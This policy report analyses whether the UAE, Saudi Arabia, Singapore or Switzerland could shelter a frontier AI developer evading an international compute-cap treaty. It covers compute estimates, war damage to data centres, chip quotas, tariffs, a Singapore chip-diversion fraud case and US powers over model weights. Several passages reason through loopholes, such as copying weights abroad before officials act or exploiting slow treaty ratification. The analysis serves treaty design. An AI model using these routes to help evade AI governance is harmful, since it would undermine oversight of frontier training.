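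The draft would offer the wrong kind of protection to an American developer escaping an American ban. Its selling point, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, is that data in the kingdom can stay under the jurisdiction of its owner's home country. If the United States were a party, its ban would therefore still apply to the developer in the hub. American courts could demand the developer's records, and Saudi Arabia would have promised not to interfere. The draft suits a bank or a foreign ministry that wants cheap power and familiar law, but a developer escaping a ban would do better under ordinary Saudi law, which has no relevant ban.

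The hub could shelter a developer in one situation. If the company re-registered in another state outside the agreement, and Saudi Arabia accepted that state as the guest country, the hub would operate under the law of a state that had no ban. Saudi Arabia could even try this after joining the agreement, by arguing that what happened inside the hub was a foreign matter. The drafters could close that gap by making each party answer for all the chips on its territory, whatever law applied to them. They would have good reason to, since Saudi Arabia has already written down how the arrangement would work.

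### Falcon, Jais, K2 and Allam

Both states have trained language models of their own. The best known is Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government. Its largest version came out in September 2023 with 180 billion weights. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight per token, which gives

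6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is almost four times the cap in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. A Gulf government therefore carried out a training run three years ago that a strict agreement would ban. However, the institute used up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon, which would have to refuse the order under an agreement.

The other models depended on foreign hardware or foreign base models. G42 and its partners trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, in 2023 on a machine in California partly owned by the American chip company Cerebras. In 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model it made by further training Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In Saudi Arabia, the larger early versions of Allam started from the weights of Meta's Llama 2. Humain now uses Allam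 in its Arabic chatbot.

The university has since trained a K2 model with 70 billion weights from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, the training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. So Abu Dhabi has the skills to train a respectable model without starting from a foreign one.

The largest American training runs had passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, many times the size of any in the Gulf, and no Gulf model has matched the best American or Chinese models at general tasks. Experience is also part of the gap. Training on a hundred thousand chips brings kinds of failure that don't occur with four thousand, and people learn to handle them mainly from experience.

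The two governments also don't seem determined to close the gap themselves. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Saudi officials were already emphasizing applications over new models before the war. Recent Gulf deals fit that pattern: Saudi Aramco is working with IBM on industrial uses, and G42 is building tools for the Spanish bank Santander. In EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), G42's chief executive talks about exporting AI services, which a company can do with somebody else's model. A Saudi or Emirati haven would probably begin when a foreign developer arrived, because neither state's own laboratories are near the limits an agreement would set.

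### The shortage of researchers

The UAE has relied on immigrants for AI talent, as it has for most other work. Just Security cites an estimate that around 15% of the country's AI talent studied there. The share is above half in Saudi Arabia and Singapore, close to 70% in the United States and more than 90% in Israel.

The figure measures where people studied, not how many there are or how good they are, so Saudi Arabia's higher share does not make it the stronger of the two. The UAE's lower share is even an advantage in one respect, since a country that has filled 85% of its AI jobs from abroad has the experience to issue visas and find school places for a few hundred more families.

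Relying on foreign researchers is a weakness because they can leave. A researcher from Bangalore or Toronto with a job in Abu Dhabi usually has a passport, relatives and former colleagues somewhere safer. Just Security draws a comparison with Israel, where many technology workers have sought to move away during its recent wars and local graduates have partly filled the gap. The UAE has few local graduates who could do the same. A relocated developer would find it even harder to replace staff, because it could not easily hire from states party to the agreement that had outlawed the work.

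### The war

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. The strikes on three Amazon sites followed within days. Six months later, in September, Amazon was still advising customers to avoid the affected parts of its network. A ceasefire that began on 8 April had broken down on 8 July, and satellite images from that month showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain.

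Iran has not hit Stargate UAE, but its April threat was serious because the site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times. The redesign now under way includes missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming and probably blast-resistant concrete. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive machines, such as those with military data, inside mountains in the north and north-east of the country. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

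Saudi Arabia's worst trouble has come from Yemen. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of western Yemen, resumed their war with the Saudi-backed government in July and have been firing at Saudi airports, oil sites and office towers. They hit the headquarters of PIF, Humain's owner, on 19 and 24 November, wounding at least 11 people in the second strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Eleven hurt in second Houthi strike within days on Riyadh's tallest tower* adds that most international flights to Riyadh have been cancelled because of the attacks. On 3 December debris from an intercepted missile tore a hole in an office building, the first strike to reach the city's centre, according to Al-Monitor's *Attack hits centre of Saudi capital for first time in Houthi war* (2026).

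Neither conflict looks close to an end. *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026) reported at the start of December that President Trump had ruled out further agreements with Iran. On 6 December the Houthis struck another tower in central Riyadh, a day after threatening it and the headquarters of Aramco, the state oil company. *Middle East War* (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues, 2026) describes US–Iran talks as deadlocked and reports that a projectile hit a tanker near the Strait of Hormuz the same day.

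American companies have stayed so far, and Amazon announced its 50 MW project with Humain during the fighting, but they may still hedge. Winston Ma, a New York University professor and AI investor, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies and clear alignment with US rules, the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". A Gulf state that hosted developers outside an international agreement would have given up both the commitments and the alignment.

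### What the war does to the cost of a data centre

Before the war, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100 MW data centre, slightly less than the two years that is normal in the United States, according to a model of data-centre economics that Just Security summarises. For the war, the model adds a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending each year. Together these are likely to push the return on a UAE site below the return on an American one.

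The three effects differ considerably in size. A rough calculation, using figures from elsewhere, is based on a 100 MW site that costs $3.8 billion, 80% of it for computing equipment.

| Effect of the war | Assumption | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Six months, at $550 million a year | $275 million |
| Insurance | 0.5% of $3.8 billion a year, for twelve years | $230 million |
| Construction | 10% of $760 million | $76 million |

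The delay costs the most, mainly because expensive chips lose value while there is no building to put them in. The table gives only rough proportions, because the $550 million is an estimate for an American site and the insurance figure is a sum that doesn't discount later years.

Just Security calls these assumptions relatively conservative. The one about insurance looks very conservative, because the wartime price that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite is ten times the assumed price. At the wartime price, insurance would cost $190 million a year and would be by far the largest item within two years. Protective walls and blast-proof panels might add 5 to 7% to the cost of a site, though that estimate comes from a company that sells them.

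All this matters to Amazon or Microsoft because they can build in Texas instead. A developer that could no longer train at home would not have that option, and might accept much worse returns. Delays would be harder to overcome. With the wartime delay, a new 100 MW site in the UAE would take about 28 months to connect, so for its first two years there a developer would have to rely on capacity that was already running when the agreement took effect.

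## What can Singapore and Switzerland offer, and how exposed are they?

Unlike the Gulf, Singapore and Switzerland can offer a developer experienced researchers, courts that foreign companies trust, and peace. But they are short of land and spare electricity. Both also depend on trade with countries that would probably join the agreement, and the US government has recently pressed each of them over chips and tariffs.

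### Research offices and incentives in Singapore

OpenAI has made the largest recent commitment to Singapore by a frontier developer. On 20 May 2026 it signed a memorandum with the government and promised more than S$300 million (about US$230 million) for the country's AI sector, according to the digital ministry's release *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (MDDI, 2026). The money will pay for an Applied AI Lab, OpenAI's first outside the United States. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Singapore AI hub with S$300 million*, reports that the company plans more than 200 technical jobs over the next few years, many of them presumably for engineers who work inside customers' organisations and adapt AI to their operations.

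OpenAI will use its Singapore hub to adapt existing models for regional uses, not to train new ones, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Bets S$300M on Singapore as Its Asian Applied AI Hub* (2026). The S$300 million investment is also modest by frontier standards. At the cost per megawatt implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE, it would pay for about six megawatts of data centre capacity.

Some frontier research takes place in Singapore. Google DeepMind has had a team there since 2025 that works on reasoning in its Gemini models. The two main universities are among Asia's strongest in computer science. The government's Economic Development Board counts more than 70 corporate "centres of excellence" for AI, and a S$1 billion public research plan runs to 2030. But recent versions of the country's best-known language models, the SEA-LION family, have mostly started from the weights of foreign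 models, including Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore probably has many people who can adapt a model and far fewer who have built a large one.

Singapore's tax incentives matter less than they used to. The ordinary corporate rate is 17%, and the government can cut it to between 5% and 15% for companies that bring skilled jobs, but since 2025 large multinationals have paid at least 15%, as in the UAE. Singapore now also offers a tax credit worth up to half of a company's qualifying spending, and pays out any unused credit in cash. People who earn at least S$30,000 a month can apply for a five-year work pass that lets them change employers freely. Most frontier researchers would qualify on salary alone.

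Singapore could also fund a developer. Its two big state investors, GIC and Temasek, together manage well over a trillion US dollars by most estimates, and GIC co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026.

### Zurich, Lausanne and Apertus

Switzerland has a deeper pool of researchers than Singapore. Google employs around 5,000 people in Zurich, its largest engineering site outside the United States. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in the city. They went there to hire people whom Google and ETH Zurich, the federal technical university, had trained. OpenAI started its office in December 2024 by hiring three researchers away from Google DeepMind, and Meta hired all three about six months later. A developer that relocated to Switzerland could recruit in the same way, but rivals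 could hire its researchers away just as quickly.

Switzerland's public institutions have also built a sizeable model. In September 2025 ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model whose larger version has 70 billion weights. They trained it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as for Falcon, the training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than six times the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and more than the largest Falcon or K2 models took.

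Apertus is still well behind the frontier, but its training is a better precedent for a haven than Falcon's, which relied on chips rented from Amazon. The Swiss trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, so no foreign cloud company could have refused the job.

The Swiss supercomputer Alps has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each with a processor of the same generation as the H100. Scientists in many fields share the machine, so a developer could not simply take it over. Its chips will also age, and the supercomputing centre told Swissinfo that lasting American limits on chip sales might affect an upgrade planned for between 2028 and 2032.

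Immigration to Switzerland would be harder than to Singapore. Citizens of the European Union can move there fairly freely, but the government allows only 8,500 permits a year for skilled workers from most other countries. A developer that brought 400 American and Asian researchers would need almost 5% of a year's permits. Corporate tax ranges from roughly 12% to 20% by canton, with a 15% minimum for large groups, so Switzerland can't undercut Singapore or the UAE by much.

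### Where would the data centre go?

Singapore and Switzerland each use a little under 60 TWh of electricity a year. A one-gigawatt data centre at full load would take about 15% of either country's supply, compared with 5% of the UAE's.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the strain on land and power. It resumed in 2022 under tight limits, and in 2023 four operators shared about 80 MW in the first round of permits. The country had about 1,400 MW of data centres in 2024, most of it used for ordinary cloud services, and the government promised at least 300 MW more in a roadmap that year. Operators compete for new capacity on efficiency and on what they bring to the economy. Many now build across the strait in Johor instead, where land is cheaper. A developer that did the same while keeping its staff in Singapore would put its chips under Malaysian authority.

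Switzerland has more space than Singapore, but getting permission to build is slow. Neighbours can appeal against building permits, and a new grid connection can take years. The country imports electricity in many winters. Voters backed a ban on new nuclear plants in 2017. The government has since proposed lifting it, but a new reactor would take well over a decade.

These limits rule out a site on the scale of Abu Dhabi's, but they would not stop a smaller violation. A thousand H100s, enough to break the draft treaty's cap within a month, need about 1.5 MW and would fit in an existing data centre in either country. The shortage of power is therefore a serious obstacle only under an agreement with a loose cap, such as the one Finke proposes.

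### What a trusted legal seat is worth

Singapore and Switzerland are safer legal bases than the Gulf states because a foreign company can sue the Singaporean or Swiss government and expect a fair hearing. Singapore has a commercial court with foreign judges. Both countries let a foreign company transfer its registration there without winding up the company. The AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025.

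However, good courts can protect a company from its host government but do little about pressure from other countries. In 2019 Facebook and its partners chose Geneva as the seat of an association that would run Libra, a planned digital currency. American and European officials objected, and Visa, Mastercard and other partners withdrew within months. In May 2021 the association, by then renamed Diem, dropped its application for a Swiss licence and moved to the United States, where it sold its assets the following year. Switzerland never expelled the association, but its members did too much business under governments that disliked the project to ignore their objections. A frontier AI developer's suppliers and customers would be in much the same position.

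### AI rules in late 2026

Singapore relies mainly on voluntary guidance for AI. It has updated its framework for AI agents with advice on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and human accountability, according to Entarabi's *OpenAI Opens Its First Applied AI Lab Outside the US in Singapore*. None of this guidance limits the size of the models companies may train.

Switzerland has no specific legislation on AI either, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from its communications office, OFCOM. It signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in March 2025 but has not ratified it. The government plans to put the convention into Swiss law with general rules on matters that touch fundamental rights, such as data protection and discrimination, and to leave most other changes to individual sectors. It had planned to publish a draft by the end of 2026, but Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund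 zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* reported in October that the consultation will now start in spring 2027.

The convention would barely affect a frontier developer even after ratification. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, sets no limit on compute, and largely exempts research on systems not yet in use. The law firm Wenger Vieli's *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an* adds that existing Swiss law has hardly any tools against systemic risks, those that threaten a whole society or economy. So no rule aimed at AI in either country would currently stop a developer from training a model that the draft treaty would ban.

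### Would they stay outside?

Singapore's and Switzerland's diplomacy mostly suggests that they would join an international ban. Their lack of a ban at home is weaker evidence of what they would do, since the parties don't have such a ban yet either.

Sheltering a developer that was fleeing a safety agreement would be awkward for Switzerland, because it will host the next global AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. The series began in Britain in 2023, where all four states signed a declaration that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the Geneva theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

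Yet the Swiss government is not keen on strict rules. In July 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, called for international regulation to be as lean as possible (*Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*, 2026). Members of the lower house from every parliamentary group then urged the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026). One of them, Linda de Ventura, went further with a motion, backed by 14 co-signatories, asking the government to use the Geneva summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks from especially capable AI. The government opposed the motion in November but partly shares its aim (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). Switzerland could still sign such a treaty if other countries led the negotiations.

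Neutrality is the usual reason for expecting Switzerland to stay out of an agreement. *Geneva as a stage*, an interview published by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), describes a country that wants to mediate fairly between the power blocs on AI. That role would be a reason to stay out of an agreement that only one bloc supported. But if Washington and Beijing had both signed, there would be no dispute between them to mediate, and Switzerland would defy both by staying out. Swiss voters also don't seem to want stricter neutrality. Swissinfo reported that in 2026 they heavily defeated an initiative that would have written it into the constitution and barred most sanctions against states at war.

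Nuclear treaties offer a rough precedent. Switzerland studied building its own bomb for years, but it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1977. Singapore ratified it in 1976. Neither has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which every nuclear power opposes. Singapore abstained in the vote to adopt it, and the Swiss government has decided more than once not to sign. On both treaties, the two countries ended up on the same side as the great powers. An AI agreement led by the United States and China would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty in having great-power support.

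Singapore has also tried to be useful to both sides. It belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and in 2025 it brought American, Chinese and other researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. Its trade in goods and services is about three times its economic output, so it has as much reason as any country to want large states to obey common rules, and it would probably rather host the agreement's inspectors than be investigated by them.

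Switzerland could temporarily become a haven because it ratifies treaties slowly. In February 2025 it decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it won't consult on the necessary law until more than two years later. Parliament must then vote, and if the treaty is important, opponents can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures in 100 days. An AI agreement could take just as long. The government can apply a treaty provisionally in urgent cases and would face heavy pressure to do so, but a developer that needed only a few months might try to use the delay. Singapore's cabinet controls a large parliamentary majority and could join an agreement within weeks.

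### Chip quotas under the Diffusion Rule

The United States has already tried to limit how many AI chips both countries could buy. In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other adversaries could buy almost none. Everyone else, including Singapore, Switzerland and the two Gulf states, would have had a national quota from 15 May.

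The rule counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The basic quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. CH++, a Swiss non-profit that promotes science and technology, criticised this as a severe limit in *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland’s AI Potential*. It equated the quota to roughly 16,500 of the newest chips, each about three times as fast as an H100, and thought Switzerland's 20 largest companies could easily use 60% of them.

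A quota of 50,000 H100s over three years is very small for a country that wants a frontier industry. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about five times as many. A country could have raised its limit to about 320,000 H100s through an operator that met strict American security conditions. But even the basic quota was far too large to prevent a violation of a low compute cap, since 50,000 H100s at half speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 11 hours. The rule also exempted small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, and that many chips would pass the same threshold in two weeks. A future agreement could not rely on quotas like these unless it also controlled how buyers used the chips.

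Switzerland responded by lobbying. Guy Parmelin, the economics minister, publicly asked whether the United States had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development. By early April 2025, the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) had hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's biggest lobbying firms, to win full access to chips (Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*). Switzerland did not threaten retaliation, and it had no other supplier.

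The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, days before it was due to take effect. No final replacement had appeared by December 2025, according to Swiss AmCham (2025), the Swiss-American chamber of commerce. Nothing indicates that Swiss lobbying caused the reversal, since the decision covered every country. Although the quotas never applied, they remain the clearest evidence that Washington is willing to treat friendly, well-governed states as a risk over AI chips.

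### Tariffs

Switzerland fared worse on tariffs. In April 2025 President Trump announced a 31% tariff on Swiss goods, though only 10% took effect at first. On 7 August the rate rose to 39%, among the highest for any country, according to Cassidy Levy's *US-Switzerland-Liechtenstein Framework Announced to Lower Reciprocal Tariffs* (2025). The rate on European Union goods was 15%.

The Swiss and US governments took 99 days to reach a deal, agreeing on 14 November to a tariff ceiling of 15%. In December the Swiss government confirmed that the lower rate applied from 14 November (*Reduction in US additional tariffs to enter into force retroactively*, 2025). Under the terms in SECO's *Joint Statement on a Framework for a United States* (2025), Switzerland would encourage at least $200 billion of private investment in the United States over five years, remove its duties on American industrial goods,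 and cooperate on screening foreign investment. It would also strengthen its cooperation on US export controls and sanctions.

The dispute was about trade, and the statement is not legally binding. But a Swiss government that had agreed to help enforce American chip controls in exchange for lower tariffs could hardly let a developer run restricted work on American chips. Switzerland had already aligned its controls on new technologies with those of its main trading partners in May 2025.

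The 2025 deal didn't settle US tariffs on Swiss goods. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs, and by late November the general rate on Swiss goods was 12.5%. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs on 14 economies for making more goods than markets need. The rate on Swiss goods would be up to 15%, which the Swiss government considers consistent with the 2025 deal (Le News' *America to raise tariffs on Swiss imports to 15%* (2026)). The rate on Singaporean goods would be up to 20%, or 10% if Singapore reached a trade agreement with Washington (The Straits Times' *US moots tariffs of up to 20% on S’pore goods* (2026)). The new tariffs have not taken effect, and requests to speak at the hearings are due by 5 January 2027 (Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026)).

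Singapore has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004, but such agreements give limited protection against tariffs. Tariffs do now take longer to impose than they did in 2025, because the new ones rest on a law that requires an investigation. The investigation behind them took more than eight months, and a developer in a haven could finish several training runs in that time.

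In August 2026 Switzerland and China agreed to abolish tariffs on 99.8% of Swiss exports after a transition (Swissinfo's *Deal reached to abolish nearly all tariffs on Swiss exports to China* (2026)). That makes the Chinese market a better alternative to the American one, but an international AI agreement that included both powers would put Swiss access to both markets at risk.

### The diverted Nvidia servers

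Singapore's most direct test has been a criminal case over servers that probably contained restricted Nvidia chips. The country came under suspicion partly because Nvidia's accounts showed that customers in Singapore received 22% of its bills in one quarter, while goods physically delivered there made up less than 1% of its revenue (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). The gap has an innocent explanation, since multinationals often pay through Singapore for equipment they use elsewhere, but this practice also makes diversion harder to spot.

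In January 2025 American lawmakers asked for strict licensing of chip exports to countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, and singled out Singapore. The next month, police there charged three men with fraud. The home affairs minister said the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off and that no foreign government was behind it.

Prosecutors say that executives of the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology company, lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by claiming that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers that went to others. Investigators found that servers from Dell and Super Micro had gone to Malaysia, but they don't know whether that was the final destination. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reported charges against four firms in July 2026. By then, police had frozen or seized S$56 million in assets, and one bungalow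 made up nearly all of that value. In mid-November, a fifth person faced 41 charges over 917 servers that two more companies had bought from Aperia (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026)). Five people and six companies now face charges, and no court has reached a verdict.

The charges are for defrauding the suppliers. Singapore does not prosecute companies for breaking American export law, but it will punish them for lying to get around it. Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told parliament that secure access to leading technology was in the national interest. By that logic, Singapore would probably act against a developer that put its access at risk, even if Singapore had not joined the agreement.

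The case is less reassuring about the speed of enforcement, because the alleged deception ran for 15 months before the first charges. The contents of the 917 servers are not public, but if each held eight H100s, a common arrangement, together they could have passed 10^24 FLOP in a little over three days. A government that does not want to be a haven may still fail to notice that servers are passing through its territory to one.

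### The four states compared

Of the four states, Singapore and Switzerland are the best suited to host a developer's legal seat and staff, but they are also the most likely to join an agreement. The table compares what each state could supply in late 2026. The last row lists each state's own models, which a frontier developer would not need if it relocated with its model weights.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Singapore | Switzerland |
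|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Easy to set up, weak protection from the rulers | Easy to set up, weak protection from the rulers | Trusted courts | Trusted courts |
| Staff | Few local researchers, easy visas | Few local researchers, easy visas | Many engineers, some frontier research | Strong universities and research offices, limited permits |
| Chips and power | 200 MW due in December, 5 GW planned | Mostly planned | About 1.4 GW of data centres, little room for more | 10,752 chips in Alps, slow permits for new sites |
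| Capital | About $1.7 trillion in state funds | About $900 billion in PIF | Two large state investors | Private wealth, no sovereign wealth fund |
| Model weights | Falcon, K2 | Allam | SEA-LION | Apertus |

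## Could a developer move there against its home government's wishes?

A developer could try to reach one of the four states in three ways. The whole company could leave. A foreign branch could grow until it no longer needed its parent. Or some of the staff could resign, emigrate and start a new company.

| Route | Staff | Chips | Model weights | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company leaves | Everyone willing to move | Must ship or replace them | Takes them along | Takes its funds along |
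| Branch becomes independent | Those already abroad | Those already abroad | Needs a copy | Relies on its parent until the split |
| Staff found a new company | Those who resign | Starts with none | Starts with none | Needs new investors |

The home state would usually be the United States, because most frontier developers are American and nearly all the others are Chinese.

### Why a whole company probably could not leave

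The fullest case against a complete departure is *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, a Californian AI safety non-profit. The essay considers a company that wants to escape American power altogether, perhaps because of strict safety rules at home, and would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property abroad. It concludes that the president could easily prevent this with existing powers, without asking Congress.

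Export rules would stop a developer from taking its chips abroad. Taking a controlled chip out of the United States is legally an export even if the chip keeps the same owner, and the president can tighten the rules by executive order. Smuggling would not get around this, because smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions from data centres that officials could easily watch.

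Money would be just as hard to move. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad by freezing assets and blocking transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. A relocating company would probably need such transactions to rent property and open a bank account abroad. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the same law, but Redwood Research thinks the ruling changes little here because a freeze, unlike a tariff, is a prohibition rather than a tax. That seems right, since the act explicitly mentions blocking and prohibiting transactions.

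Redwood Research believes IEEPA could also stop a transfer of model weights, but this is less certain because the act does not let the president block exports of "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. A developer could argue that weights, which are long lists of numbers, are information too.

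A company that did get away would still depend on suppliers that the United States could restrict. In 2020 the United States barred foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Within months, Huawei lost its main manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. The United States could do the same to a developer that left. Every major international bank wants to do business in the United States, so American sanctions might make it hard for the developer even to pay salaries. Moving its legal seat might not end American taxation either. Since 2004, when a company has re-registered abroad and its old shareholders own at least 80% of it, the United States has generally still taxed it as an American company unless it does substantial business in the new country.

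Redwood Research also expects Washington to have the political will to stop a frontier developer from leaving. It compares such a departure to the arms maker Lockheed Martin moving to Canada, and thinks Washington would probably block a move even to a close ally.

People could abandon their American assets and start again abroad. Redwood Research accepts this, but expects them to lose their competitive position unless they were already extremely far ahead. That expectation depends on their American rivals continuing to train. Under an agreement, both those rivals and the Chinese ones would have stopped. A developer could then arrive abroad with a tenth of its old compute and still improve its models faster than anyone else. But the United States would also have a stronger reason to stop the developer, because China and the other parties would expect it to.

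### Rented chips and other objections

One objection from readers of the essay was that frontier developers rent much of their compute, so a company could move its headquarters to Europe and keep using American data centres. But the company would then still be within reach of the government it was trying to escape. Leicht thinks the Trump administration could restrict remote access to American chips as well as their export, and in November 2026 the administration moved to limit what Chinese companies can rent overseas. If the United States had joined an agreement, renting chips there for restricted work would be impossible anyway.

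Another reader asked why a government that lets Nvidia sell chips to China would stop a developer from leaving. The essay answers that chip exports make money for American companies, while a departing developer would take its profits and taxes with it. A government can also cut off future chip sales if AI becomes more important, but it can't easily make a company come back.

Others thought the location of today's chips matters little over two years or more, since new chips will replace them. This is a fair point against the export rules, but it makes the supply chain more important. A developer abroad could do without its old American chips if it could buy new ones, but the Huawei case suggests it could not buy them.

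Capital might be a bigger obstacle than the essay allows. American venture investment was about $340 billion in 2025, compared with $58 billion in Europe. Gulf funds could fill part of that gap for one company, as MGX's $49 billion AI fund suggests, but not for several.

Leicht reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, after some Europeans had suggested that Anthropic might move to Europe to get away from the Pentagon. Anthropic alone had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a 2.2-gigawatt American campus, and more capacity on the way from Google and others. Europe's public AI supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI chips in total. The most ambitious European project, a one-gigawatt site in France, still existed only as a memorandum, and the European Union's planned "gigafactories" would not open before 2028.

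The Gulf, by contrast, could match this one American campus by about 2028, though with chips that Washington has licensed for particular uses. A Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast as an H100, so the campus's million Trainium2s equal roughly 670,000 H100s. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would provide about 253,000 H100-equivalents, over a third of that. Epoch AI expects about two million from the full gigawatt, or three times the American campus. Computing capacity would thus grow about eightfold from the first phase while power grew fivefold, presumably because the later phases would use newer, more efficient chips.

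Leicht's figures also measure what a developer needs to keep up with American rivals. Even the 57,000 European accelerators could exceed the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft within a day.

### Does American law control model weights?

Redwood Research writes that moving the intellectual property would be illegal. One reader replied that no export restrictions seem to cover weights, which was roughly true of the rules in force. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but that requirement never took effect.

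The absence of a rule gives a developer little protection, as events in June 2026 showed. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including access by any foreign person, even its own employees. Anthropic suspended both models, DiMolfetta reported the next day in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (2026).

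The government then backed down in stages. A second letter, on 26 June, let named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A third letter withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

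The legal basis was weak. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that export rules could cover controlled technical information in a model's answers, but the letter identified no such information and targeted the models themselves. BIS, the bureau that runs export controls, has said that potential access to controlled information does not count as releasing it. The essay also argues that Commerce probably did not rely on the official list of controlled items, because the category for model weights was to come from the Biden administration's rule.

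Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before Congress as a response to the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global. BIS sends is-informed letters to companies privately, so other developers could have received similar ones without the public knowing.

As of December 2026, no published rule appears to stop an American developer from sending its weights to a subsidiary in Singapore or Abu Dhabi. But the government can impose a licence requirement without notice, and Anthropic immediately obeyed one that it might have defeated in court. A developer that wanted a copy of its weights abroad would have to send it before officials became worried. Once the copy was in a haven, an American court could punish the people who sent it but could not get it back.

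### The governments that courted Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave foreign governments an unusual chance to test whether a frontier developer would move. Anthropic had refused contract terms allowing use for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that Rosen (2026), a technology policy researcher at Oxford, calls unprecedented for an American company.

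Britain made the most practical offer, which was to expand Anthropic's existing British branch. Officials at its technology department drew up plans for a larger London office and a second stock market listing there, with support from the prime minister's office, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. They intended to present the plans to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, during a visit in late May. Anthropic already had around 200 employees in Britain, according to AI News.

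Austria was more ambitious. In late June, the export order on Anthropic's models prompted it to urge the European Union to explore hosting the company (Abdullahi 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Knudsen (2026), in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, described Austria's letter as an offer of a "new home" and doubted that it was realistic. The export order would also have made the offer very difficult to accept, because Anthropic could not have taken its best models to Europe without an American licence.

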